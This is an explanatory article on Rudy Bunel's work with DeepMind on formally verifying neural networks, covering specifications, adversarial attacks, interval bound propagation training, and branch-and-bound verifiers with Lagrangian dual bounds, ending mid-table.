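# Rudy Bunel and DeepMind's research programme on robust and verified AI

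## How DeepMind framed the problem, and where Bunel came in

Rudy Bunel is a computer scientist who works mainly on the formal verification of neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, and formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. From about 2018, Bunel wrote several papers with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where Pushmeet Kohli led a group working on the reliability of neural networks.

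Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) set out the group's programme in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post on DeepMind's website dated 28 March 2019. The post was also known as "Towards Robust and Verified AI", the title under which Wiblin and Harris (2019) listed it in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

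The post uses the programmer's definition of a bug, which is any behaviour inconsistent with the system's specification. Software engineers have had tools for finding bugs for decades, from unit tests to formal proofs. Machine learning developers usually did less. They trained a model on one set of data and measured its accuracy on another, which gives the average performance but very little information about the worst case. In the post's example, a network labels a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, it labels the photograph as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. This is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make the network answer wrongly. A test set of ordinary photographs is very unlikely to contain one.

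Kohli and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. Testing means searching efficiently for inputs on which a model breaks its specification. Training means changing the learning procedure so that the model fits both the data and the specification. Proving means establishing that no input of interest can make the model break its specification. Resistance to image noise is one of many possible specifications, and they also mention safety constraints and consistency with the laws of physics.

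### Writing a specification down

For any of this to work, someone has to turn the requirement into mathematics. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), with Bunel among the co-authors, use the following form in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*:

c·z + d ≤ 0 for every input in X(x₀)

Here x₀ is an ordinary input, such as a photograph from the test set, and X(x₀) is the set of inputs around it that the requirement covers. The vector z holds the network's outputs for a given input. The vector c and the number d define the combination of those outputs that must stay at or below zero.

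A classifier for handwritten digits produces ten scores, one per digit, and picks the digit with the highest score. Suppose x₀ is a picture of a 3, and the requirement is that 8 never outscores 3. Then c is +1 in the position for 8, −1 in the position for 3 and 0 elsewhere, d is 0, and the inequality becomes z₈ − z₃ ≤ 0. Requiring that no wrong digit outscores 3 takes nine such inequalities, one per wrong digit. The set X(x₀) contains every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in x₀ by at most ε, the perturbation radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and all the pixels may change at once.

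The same form covers requirements unrelated to attacks. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) apply it to a network whose single output should never fall when its inputs rise. Here X(x₀) is the set of inputs at least as large as x₀ in every coordinate, and the inequality requires the output at x₀ minus the output at any such input to be at most zero.

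The formula is linear in the outputs, so the group had to extend it for requirements such as conservation of energy. It is also local, so a proof for one picture of a 3 covers only the neighbourhood of that picture, not other pictures of a 3.

### Attacks and proofs

Checking a specification means finding the largest value that c·z + d reaches over the set. The specification holds if this maximum is zero or less; otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Even a small image has too many permitted variants to check one by one, so researchers bound the maximum from below with attacks or from above with verifiers.

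An attack searches the set for a bad input, and any value it finds is a lower bound on the maximum. The standard method is projected gradient descent. It computes the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the violation, takes a step that way, moves the image back into the permitted set if it has left it, and repeats. The search may stop at a local peak, and a specification can then appear to hold when a violation exists, as Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) explain in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small network and a picture of an eight. At ε = 0.1, an attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts produced only images that the network still labelled correctly. An exhaustive search of the same set found an image that the network labels a two.

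Testing against weak attacks had already misled people. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-examined several published defences. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the images that the network misclassifies, so the researchers used an attack that needs no gradient. It estimates the slope by nudging the image both ways along random directions and comparing the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% under the original style of attack to below 10%. On the larger ImageNet collection, another's fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data, stayed close to its original 47%. That figure is an upper limit on the true accuracy, because a stronger attack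 could lower it.

A verifier computes a number that the maximum provably cannot exceed. If that number is zero or less, the specification is proved. Kohli describes this in the interview as asking a network infinitely many questions at once. A room contains infinitely many points, but six planes enclose them all. A verifier similarly tracks an enclosure through the network instead of individual points.

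Two properties matter in a verifier. It is sound if every proof it produces is correct, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every specification as true or false. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

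a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), y = −a − b

The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. Each hidden neuron can reach 4 on its own, so a verifier that bounds the neurons separately can show only that y is at least −8, which is too weak to prove the property. But a and b can never both be positive, so the true minimum is −4 and the property holds. The verifier is sound because −8 is a correct lower bound, but incomplete because it fails to prove a true property. Treating the cases x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 0 separately gives −4, and branch and bound automates this kind of splitting.

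Complete methods decide such properties exactly. This problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that the worst-case running time of every known complete method grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Qin and colleagues reported in early 2019 that complete methods had not scaled past networks with a few thousand parameters, while incomplete ones could handle several hundred thousand. The verifier that Kohli and colleagues describe in the post is sound but incomplete, so when it fails to find a proof, the specification may be false or the bound may be too loose.

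### Searching for rare failures

For systems that act over many steps, the group's main contribution was better testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and focused on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a carmaker decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles in random testing to be reasonably confident that the car meets that standard.

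To find failures more efficiently, they trained a second network to predict, from the starting conditions of a run, the probability that the agent will fail. A good agent fails so rarely that there are hardly any failures to learn from. One of their agents, after 300,000 training runs, failed about once in 110,000 runs. So they used data from earlier in the same agent's training, when it was weaker and failed often, and gave the predictor the training stage of each run as an input. To look for a failure, the tester draws a batch of starting conditions at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with a new batch until the agent fails.

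To estimate the failure rate rather than just find one failure, the researchers sampled risky starting conditions more often than they normally occur, then gave each observed failure a smaller weight to compensate. The best rate for sampling a condition is proportional to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability. The weighting keeps the estimate correct on average even if the failure predictor is inaccurate, as long as it never assigns zero risk where a failure is possible. An inaccurate predictor mostly increases the number of runs needed.

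Uesato and colleagues tried this on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives their results for the median agent in the failure search, and the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| | Car, random testing | Car, guided testing | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, guided testing |
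|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Expected time to find a failure | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. These figures exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for the car and 70 for the humanoid. Including that training, the speed-ups are 27-fold and 61-fold. For the humanoid, random testing would have needed more runs than the training itself to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36, while the guided search identified a version that was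 more than three times as reliable.

The method depends on the weak agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may steer the tests away from it, and with a limited number of runs the estimated risk will often be too low. The authors suggest running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the number of runs needed. A simulator can also detect collisions and falls automatically, whereas many of the failures people worry about in real systems are harder to define.

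### Why the authors thought it mattered

Kohli and colleagues argue in the post that when a system is deployed in a high-stakes setting, a single mistake may have large consequences, so even a very small probability of failure can be unacceptable, and a weak test gives a false sense of security. They add that failures need not involve an attacker, and mention agents that matched human performance on average at navigating mazes but failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Kohli makes a similar point about software defects in the interview, where he says that it is no use hoping nobody will find them, because either an adversary or nature will.

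Kohli also rejects the view that safety work slows progress. He compares it to a seatbelt, which makes little difference to whether a driver arrives after one kilometre but a great deal on a drive around the world. On this view, reliability is part of what allows people to use a powerful system at all. The analogy is reasonable for systems in long or wide use, but it does not settle how much effort should go into reliability before a system becomes more capable. When the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked whether some capabilities research should wait for reliability work, Kohli said it depends on the context.

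Kohli described the group as a sister team to DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, which studies artificial general intelligence, meaning systems able in principle to solve any problem. The two teams shared techniques, and Kohli's group worked on problems in present systems. Kohli thought the underlying problems were mostly the same, but said that specifying what a system should do gets harder as the system becomes more general. A system with a narrow job needs only a narrow language for this, and nobody knows what language would work for a system that can do anything.

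Specification is the weak point of the whole programme, as DeepMind's researchers acknowledged. The post lists learning specifications among its open problems, because correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. In the interview, Kohli said that "you can only verify what you can specify". He called formal verification of useful systems very hard but something researchers could work towards, and thought that deciding what to verify was the more critical problem. Specifications about pixels are easy to write, which is a large part of why so much of the early work used them. Uesato and colleagues noted in their paper on agents that many researchers had already begun to question the practical value of such specifications.

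### Bunel's place in the work

The post's closing note names seven members of the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group: Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. Bunel appears in a separate, longer list of collaborators from across DeepMind.

Bunel's work with Kohli is older than that. The *Rudy Bunel* page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists joint papers from 2016 onwards, the earliest of them on neural networks and computer programs. Their first joint paper on verification was *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), which gives Bunel's affiliation as Oxford and Kohli's as DeepMind. Its introduction quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and not their absence. The paper goes on to stress that a verifier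 has to prove that no counterexample can exist, not just fail to find one. The 2019 post makes much the same case to a wider audience. Since Kohli co-authored both, the resemblance is not evidence of who thought of it first.

Bunel's 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Formal verification of neural networks*, treats verification as an optimisation problem. Each attempt ends with either a proof that a property holds or a concrete case that violates it. The thesis aims to extend verification methods to more kinds of property and to larger networks.

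The affiliations on the papers do not settle when Bunel joined DeepMind. Qin and colleagues list Bunel under DeepMind's address in February 2019, but the branch-and-bound paper of September 2019 and *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, February 2020) both give Oxford. Bunel co-wrote Gowal's paper on training and several papers on proof, but neither of Uesato's papers on testing.

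## Training networks so that they can be verified

Verifiers rarely succeed on networks whose developers did not plan for verification. For *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran a strong verifier on adversarially trained image classifiers. Given 1,000 seconds per image, it could not prove safety on any of the first ten images. Verified training instead computes bounds during training, so that the network learns weights for which a proof is easy to find. The DeepMind group's best-known method for this is interval bound propagation (IBP). Other researchers had already trained networks with intervals, but the training was unstable and the results were poor. Gowal and colleagues made the method work on larger networks in their 2018 paper.

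### How interval bound propagation works

IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. At the input, the limits for each pixel are its value minus ε and its value plus ε. A typical layer then does two things: it takes weighted sums of its inputs, and it applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), to each sum. For the weighted sums, it is easiest to describe an interval by its centre μ and its radius r:

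new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W|r

Here W is the table of weights, b is a list of constants, and |W| is the same table with the minus signs removed. The layer transforms the centre as it would any ordinary input. The radii add up regardless of the weights' signs, because in the worst case every input is off in the most harmful direction. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the new ends. For example, [−1, 1] becomes [0, 1]. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

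A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows both the method and its weakness:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.6, for x between −1 and 1

The task is to prove that f is always positive. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so its centre and radius are both 0.5. The second's lies between 0 and 1.5, so its centre and radius are both 0.75. The output has centre 2 × 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.85 and radius 2 × 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75, so IBP computes a range from −0.9 to 2.6. The true range is 0.1 to 1.1, with the minimum at x = 0, so f is positive but IBP cannot prove it. The output could reach −0.9 only if the first neuron output 0 while the second output 1.5, but the second outputs 1.5 only at x = 1, where the first outputs 1. IBP does not track such links between neurons, and the resulting error tends to grow quickly with the number of layers.

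Gowal and colleagues removed some of this error at the last layer. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single neuron h between 0 and 1, and the scores for the digits 3 and 8 are 2h and h. Separate bounds on the scores would allow 8 to outscore 3 by as much as 1. But 8's score minus 3's is h − 2h = −h, which is never positive. Since the last layer and the specification are both linear, the researchers merged them into one linear function of the last hidden layer and bounded that directly. In symbols, c·(Wh + b) + d becomes (Wᵀc)·h + (c·b + d), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

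### Training on the bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The IBP loss has two parts:

L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

The function ℓ is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that shrinks as the score of the correct class y rises relative to the others. The first part applies ℓ to the network's actual scores z. The second applies it to pessimistic scores ẑ, which use the lower limit on the correct class's score and the upper limit on every other class's score. The number κ sets the balance between fitting the data and satisfying the specification.

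Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. Then κ falls gradually, usually to one half, while ε rises to its target. The gradual rise in ε proved essential, because a full-sized ε makes the intervals in a large untrained network extremely wide. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a target ε of 0.4, networks trained without the gradual rise reached at best 11.35% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Merging the last layer and using cross-entropy mattered less. Together they lowered the verified error of the smallest network by about five percentage points, and they helped larger networks less.

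IBP is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a rival verified method by Eric Wong and colleagues. The researchers could therefore train networks with up to 17 million parameters on the smaller datasets, and do many more trial runs.

### The 2018 results

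The usual measure is the verified error rate, the share of test images that the network either misclassifies or cannot be proved to classify correctly under every permitted change. Gowal and colleagues computed it with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image, and counted an image as a failure if neither the solver nor a less computationally demanding fallback reached a result.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP lowered the best verified error rate from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, it lowered the rate from 78.22% to 67.96%. (An earlier method from the same group had reached 73.33%, but at a slightly smaller ε.) At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP reached 49.98%, which was worse than the 46.11% that Wong and colleagues had published. The researchers also trained the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels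 and an ε of 1/255. Its verified error rate was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

These numbers were surprising because IBP is one of the loosest bounding methods available. According to the paper, a network can adapt during training until the loose bound becomes tight. The evidence is the verified error of the same trained networks, computed once with intervals alone and once with the exact solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 the results were 8.21% and 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they were 68.44% and 67.96%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the gap was wider, 55.88% against 49.98%, so the claim holds better for large perturbations than for small ones.

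Training could adapt the small network above by shrinking the weight on its second neuron from 1 to 0.3. The interval bound would then rise from −0.9 to 0.15, which proves that f is positive, and the gap between the bound and the true minimum would shrink from 1.0 to 0.3. But the network would compute a different function, whose output at x = 1 is 2.15 instead of 1.1. The original function was already positive, so the change would make the proof possible without fixing any fault.

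### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The main objection to IBP is that its loss, built on loose bounds, penalises weights that make the network hard to analyse, even when they are harmless or useful. On the small ImageNet images, the error on unaltered pictures rose from 48.84% with ordinary training to 84.04% with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rose from 16.66% to 50.51%. Gowal and colleagues noticed that the first-layer filters in their trained networks were mostly close to zero, and suggested that IBP strongly limits a network's usable capacity.

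Training a network to be robust lowers its accuracy somewhat, even if nobody tries to prove that it is robust. *CTBENCH* helps to separate this loss from the further loss that comes with training for verification, because Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in several ways. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 91.27% accuracy, adversarial training at 8/255 gave 78.71%, and IBP gave 48.51%. The drop from adversarial training to IBP was therefore about 30 percentage points, more than twice the drop from ordinary to adversarial training. The adversarially trained and IBP networks resisted strong attacks about equally well, classifying 35.93% and 35.48% of images correctly. But the verifier could prove robustness on 35.28% of the images for the IBP network, and on almost none for the adversarially trained one.

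Training on tighter bounds has usually produced worse networks, even though a tighter bound would penalise fewer harmless weights. Mao and colleagues cite research that attributes this to the loss becoming less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes it harder to minimise.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Bunel and several of the 2018 co-authors later took a different approach, using both attacks and IBP in training. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and IBP gives an upper bound. After training, a better verifier can do the proofs.

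De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, trained networks on attacked images and used intervals only for a penalty. To give the network a margin of robustness, they ran the attacks over a region with a radius at least 1.6 times the one they meant to verify. The penalty targets ambiguous ReLUs, whose input may be negative or positive. If the input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the usual relaxation replaces the ReLU's graph with a triangle of area ½·(−l)·u. In the small network above, the triangles have areas of 0.5 and 0.375. Shrinking these triangles during training makes the relaxation more accurate, which helps the branch-and-bound verifier that checks the network afterwards.

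On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the new method reached 78.19% ordinary accuracy and 61.97% verified accuracy, up from 70.16% and 50.02% for IBP in 2018. COLT, the best earlier method of this kind, did about as well but took more than three times as long to train. At 8/255 the new method did worse than plain IBP. Its verified accuracy was 27.87%, against about 34% for an improved version of IBP from 2021, although that version used a network eight times larger.

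The next paper was more general. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, now with Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, call a family of losses expressive if a single number α moves it continuously from the attack loss, at α = 0, up to the IBP loss, at α = 1. They built three simple examples. One, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

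L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses instead, and CC-IBP averages the differences between class scores before computing the loss. If the attack loss is 0.5, the IBP loss is 8 and α is one half, MTL-IBP gives 4.25 and Exp-IBP gives 2. The 2018 loss was also a weighted average, but it combined the bound with the loss on unaltered images rather than attacked ones.

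CC-IBP reached 80.09% ordinary and 63.78% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reached 53.35% and 35.44%. On the small ImageNet images, Exp-IBP reached 22.73% and 13.30%, compared with 15.96% and 6.13% for the 2018 network. The best α depended heavily on the radius. It was around 0.01 or less for MTL-IBP and CC-IBP at 2/255, where branch and bound can do most of the verification after training, and around 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective.

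De Palma and colleagues found that the networks with the best balance of ordinary and verified performance were often not those whose training loss came closest to the true worst case, although many researchers had assumed they would be. They tested this on held-out CIFAR-10 images. Because finding the true worst case takes too much computation, they approximated it with 15 seconds of branch and bound per score difference. At 2/255, losses that overestimated the worst case did better. They concluded that being able to tune the balance matters more than the exact formula. In support of this, SABR, a rival method that also fits their definition, performed about as well as their own three once they had tuned it carefully.

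### The trade-off in 2026

The later papers answer the objection much better for small perturbations than for large ones. The newest methods are attempts to recover accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, in which the student learns to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher while also training on bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, in which the student matches the teacher's output probabilities instead. The table gives ordinary and verified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first four rows come from Mao and colleagues, who retuned the older methods, and the last two from Melis and colleagues.

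| Training method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.27% | – | 91.27% | – |
| Adversarial training | 88.67% | about 0 | 78.71% | about 0 |
| IBP, with later improvements | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

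At 2/255, mixing attacks with bounds improved on IBP by more than eight points in verified accuracy and eleven in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by several points, but verified accuracy has hardly changed. SortNet, an architecture designed for robustness that does not use ReLUs, has a higher verified accuracy at 8/255, at 40.39%. At 2/255, it is only slightly ahead of IBP and well behind the newer methods.

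Small differences between the newer methods mean little, because they depend on tuning. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, its verified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, not 64.60%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that comparing single settings is misleading, since each method can trade ordinary accuracy against verified accuracy. They ran 300 automated tuning trials per method on each benchmark and kept the settings at which neither accuracy could rise without the other falling. At 8/255, well-tuned IBP was still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy was the priority, and the differences between methods were modest. The researchers conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead, by more than earlier papers had reported.

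Kaulen and colleagues also found that many published figures are too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images, as De Palma and colleagues openly did in 2023 to match earlier work. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10.

At a radius of 8/255, a developer still gives up both ordinary accuracy and measured robustness to get a proof. The teacher for AD-CERT classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly and its student 53.69%, a loss of almost 20 percentage points. Under strong attacks, the student was about five points worse than the teacher.

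## Proving properties by branch and bound with dual bounds

Verified training changes the network until a loose bound is good enough, but a verifier works with a fixed network, so any extra precision must come from more computation. Much of Bunel's work is about using that computation well.

### Verification as minimisation

In their paper on a unified view of verification, Bunel and colleagues turn every property into a question about the minimum of a single number. They add layers to the end of the network so that its new output is positive exactly when the property holds. To check that a 3 outscores an 8, the added layer computes z₃ − z₈. This is the earlier formulation with the sign reversed, so a positive lower bound now proves the property, and a positive minimum is the margin by which it holds. Branch and bound then works as follows:

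1. Compute a lower bound on the minimum with a relaxation, and an upper bound by running the network on some permitted input.
2. If the upper bound is negative, stop, because that input is a counterexample.
3. If the lower bound is positive, discard the problem, because it cannot contain a counterexample.
4. Otherwise split the problem into smaller ones and treat each in the same way. The property is proved when no problems are left.

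A split can halve the range of one input, or fix one ambiguous ReLU as passing (its input is positive) or blocking (its input is negative). Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and the bound is exact. But 50 ambiguous ReLUs have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the method is practical only if it can discard most of them early.

Earlier verifiers came out of work on logic solvers and looked quite different from branch and bound. Reluplex, by Guy Katz and colleagues, assigns a value to every neuron, repairs violated constraints one at a time, and splits a ReLU when it has had to repair it too often. Planet, by Rüdiger Ehlers, tries combinations of passing and blocking states and abandons those that prove impossible. Bunel and colleagues showed that both are forms of branch and bound that differ in what they split and how they bound. For example, suppose a ReLU's input lies between −0.5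 and 1.5. When the input is 0, Reluplex's relaxation allows any output up to 1.5, while Planet's, the triangle described earlier, allows outputs only up to 0.375.

Seeing the tools this way made it easier to combine their strengths. The researchers kept Planet's triangles but recomputed them after every split, because each split narrows the ranges and so shrinks the triangles. They also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. To choose which input to split, their best version, BaBSB, tries halving each input's range and estimates the bounds on both halves with a fast formula by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. It then picks the input whose worse half has the highest bound.

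The main test was to check 188 properties of networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Reluplex, the best of the older tools, settled 79.26% of the properties within two hours each. BaBSB settled 98.40% within one hour each, and it reached Reluplex's success rate about 100 times faster. It spent longer on each subproblem, 1.81 seconds against 0.30, but needed far fewer of them. Some of the speed-up may come from the solver used for linear programs, which are optimisation problems with only linear formulas. Bunel and colleagues point out in the longer 2019 version that Reluplex and Planet used a different and potentially slower one.

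Splitting inputs stops working for images, because even a small digit has 784 pixels. The 2019 version added BaBSR, which splits ReLUs instead. It estimates how much fixing each ambiguous ReLU would raise the bound, using one backward pass through the network for all the estimates. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR beat both a general-purpose integer programming solver and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, it did best overall, but the general-purpose solver was slightly ahead on the hardest properties. A variant that computed the tightest available bounds at every step solved no properties in the time allowed. The researchers identified the linear programs as the main bottleneck. Each took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than two seconds on the larger one.

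### Pricing constraints instead of enforcing them

DeepMind already had a way to avoid the linear programs. Dvijotham and colleagues treat a network as a list of equations, two per layer. One says that each neuron's input is the right weighted sum, and the other that its output is the right function of its input. Their method allows violations of these equations but charges a price for each mismatch. The real network has no mismatches and pays nothing, so its true minimum is still among the options. The minimum with violations allowed can therefore only be the same or lower, which makes it a valid lower bound whatever the prices are. This is a dual bound. (They wrote it as an upper bound on the violation, which comes to the same thing.)

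Without the equations linking neurons, the method can minimise over each neuron separately, which takes very little computation. It then adjusts the Lagrange multipliers to raise the resulting lower bound, which is valid even if the method stops early. It also works for smooth activation functions, which Reluplex and Planet cannot handle, and for limits on how many pixels an attacker may change. For ReLU networks, the optimal multipliers give the same bound as Planet's linear program. If that bound is too loose, running the method longer does not help, because it never splits the problem into smaller ones.

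*Lagrangian Decomposition*, which Bunel and colleagues wrote with researchers from both Oxford and DeepMind, brought the two lines together. It cuts the network into larger pieces, each containing one layer of ReLUs, relaxed to triangles, and the weighted sums that follow. Two neighbouring pieces share the values that pass between them. The method gives each piece its own copy of those values and prices the disagreement:

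q(ρ) = min [ output + Σₖ ρₖ·(x_B,k − x_A,k) ]

Here x_A,k is the copy in the piece before boundary k, x_B,k is the copy in the piece after it, and ρₖ is the vector of Lagrange multipliers. Every choice of ρ gives a valid lower bound.

### The example, continued

The small network from the previous section shows how this works:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.6, for x between −1 and 1

Its true minimum is 0.1, but interval bounds gave only −0.9. The second ReLU has a minus sign, so a lower bound on f needs an upper limit on that ReLU. The top edge of its triangle is the line 0.75(x + 1). The first ReLU has a plus sign and can stay as it is, because the lower edges of its triangle are the ReLU itself. Now give each term its own copy of x, called a and b, and charge a price ρ on b − a:

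2·ReLU(a) − 0.75(b + 1) + 0.6 + ρ(b − a)

Collecting the terms gives [2·ReLU(a) − ρa] + (ρ − 0.75)b − 0.15. The two copies no longer interact, so each can be minimised separately between −1 and 1.

| Price ρ | Lowest value of the a part | Lowest value of the b part | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.4 |

With a multiplier of 0, the copies can take different values, which gives the interval bound. The first three rows also show how the method finds better multipliers. At 0 and 0.5, the b part is lowest at b = 1 and the a part at a = 0. Since b is larger than a, the method raises the multiplier on b − a. At 0.75, both parts can reach their lowest values with a = b = 0, and the bound cannot improve further. A multiplier of 1 is too high, but the bound it gives is still valid.

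The best bound, −0.15, does not prove that f is positive, because the straight line is too loose a substitute for the second ReLU. So branch and bound splits on the sign of x + 0.5. If x is at least −0.5, the second ReLU equals x + 0.5 exactly. The old multiplier of 0.75 still gives a bound of −0.15, but raising it to 1 gives a bound of 0.1. If x is below −0.5, both ReLUs output 0 and f is 0.6. f is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

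The example copies x once per neuron to keep the arithmetic short. The actual method copies variables between layers instead, and a large network has thousands of dual variables.

### How much the new dual added

Dvijotham's dual has two sets of variables, μ for mismatches in the neurons' inputs and λ for mismatches in their outputs. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, using μ alone in the new dual, as ρ, never gives a worse bound than using μ and λ together in the old one. In the example, take μ = −0.75 for the first neuron and 0.75 for the second. The new dual gives −0.15. The old one also gives −0.15 if λ is −2 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, but only −0.9 if the second λ is 0.5. Both duals give the same bound once their variables are optimal, so the new one's advantage is that it reaches a good bound sooner.

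In practice that advantage was modest. The researchers ran BaBSR on three networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with a limit of one hour per property. On the deepest network, the average time was 3,007 seconds with linear programs, 509 with Dvijotham's dual and 385 with the faster of two algorithms for the new dual. The share of properties that ran out of time was 54%, 9.6% and 6.8% respectively. Replacing linear programs with either dual therefore accounted for most of the gain. Part of that gain came from hardware, since the linear programs ran on a single processor core and the dual methods on a graphics processor (GPU). But the dual methods suit a GPU because they use the same matrix operations as running and training a network, so a GPU can bound hundreds of subproblems at once.

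### BaDNB

In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the rest of the verifier around these fast bounds and called the result BaDNB. To find out how tight the bounds needed to be, they first compared five bounding methods inside the same branch-and-bound procedure on a network with 6,244 ReLUs. Linear programs gave the tightest bounds and needed only 2,737 subproblems on average, but took 1,237 seconds. Formulas that compute a bound in a single pass were much faster per subproblem, but the verifier went through 736,000 subproblems and still ran out of time on 84% of the properties. The better of the two decomposition algorithms gave bounds of intermediate tightness and was the fastest of the five methods overall, at 499 seconds.

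The new verifier also chooses its splits more carefully. It uses a quick score like BaBSR's to shortlist at most two ReLUs per layer, then computes actual bounds for both halves of each candidate split. On the deepest network, this cut the average time from 234 to 32 seconds. The verifier now computes the ranges of the hidden neurons once at the start instead of updating them after each split. This loosened the bounds and, on the smallest network, raised the number of subproblems from about 57,000 to 97,000, but the total time still fell from 385 to 329 seconds.

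The table gives average times in seconds, with the share of properties that timed out in brackets. Each timeout counts as one hour. All five networks classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | ReLUs | BaBSR, linear programs | BaBSR, decomposition | BaDNB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
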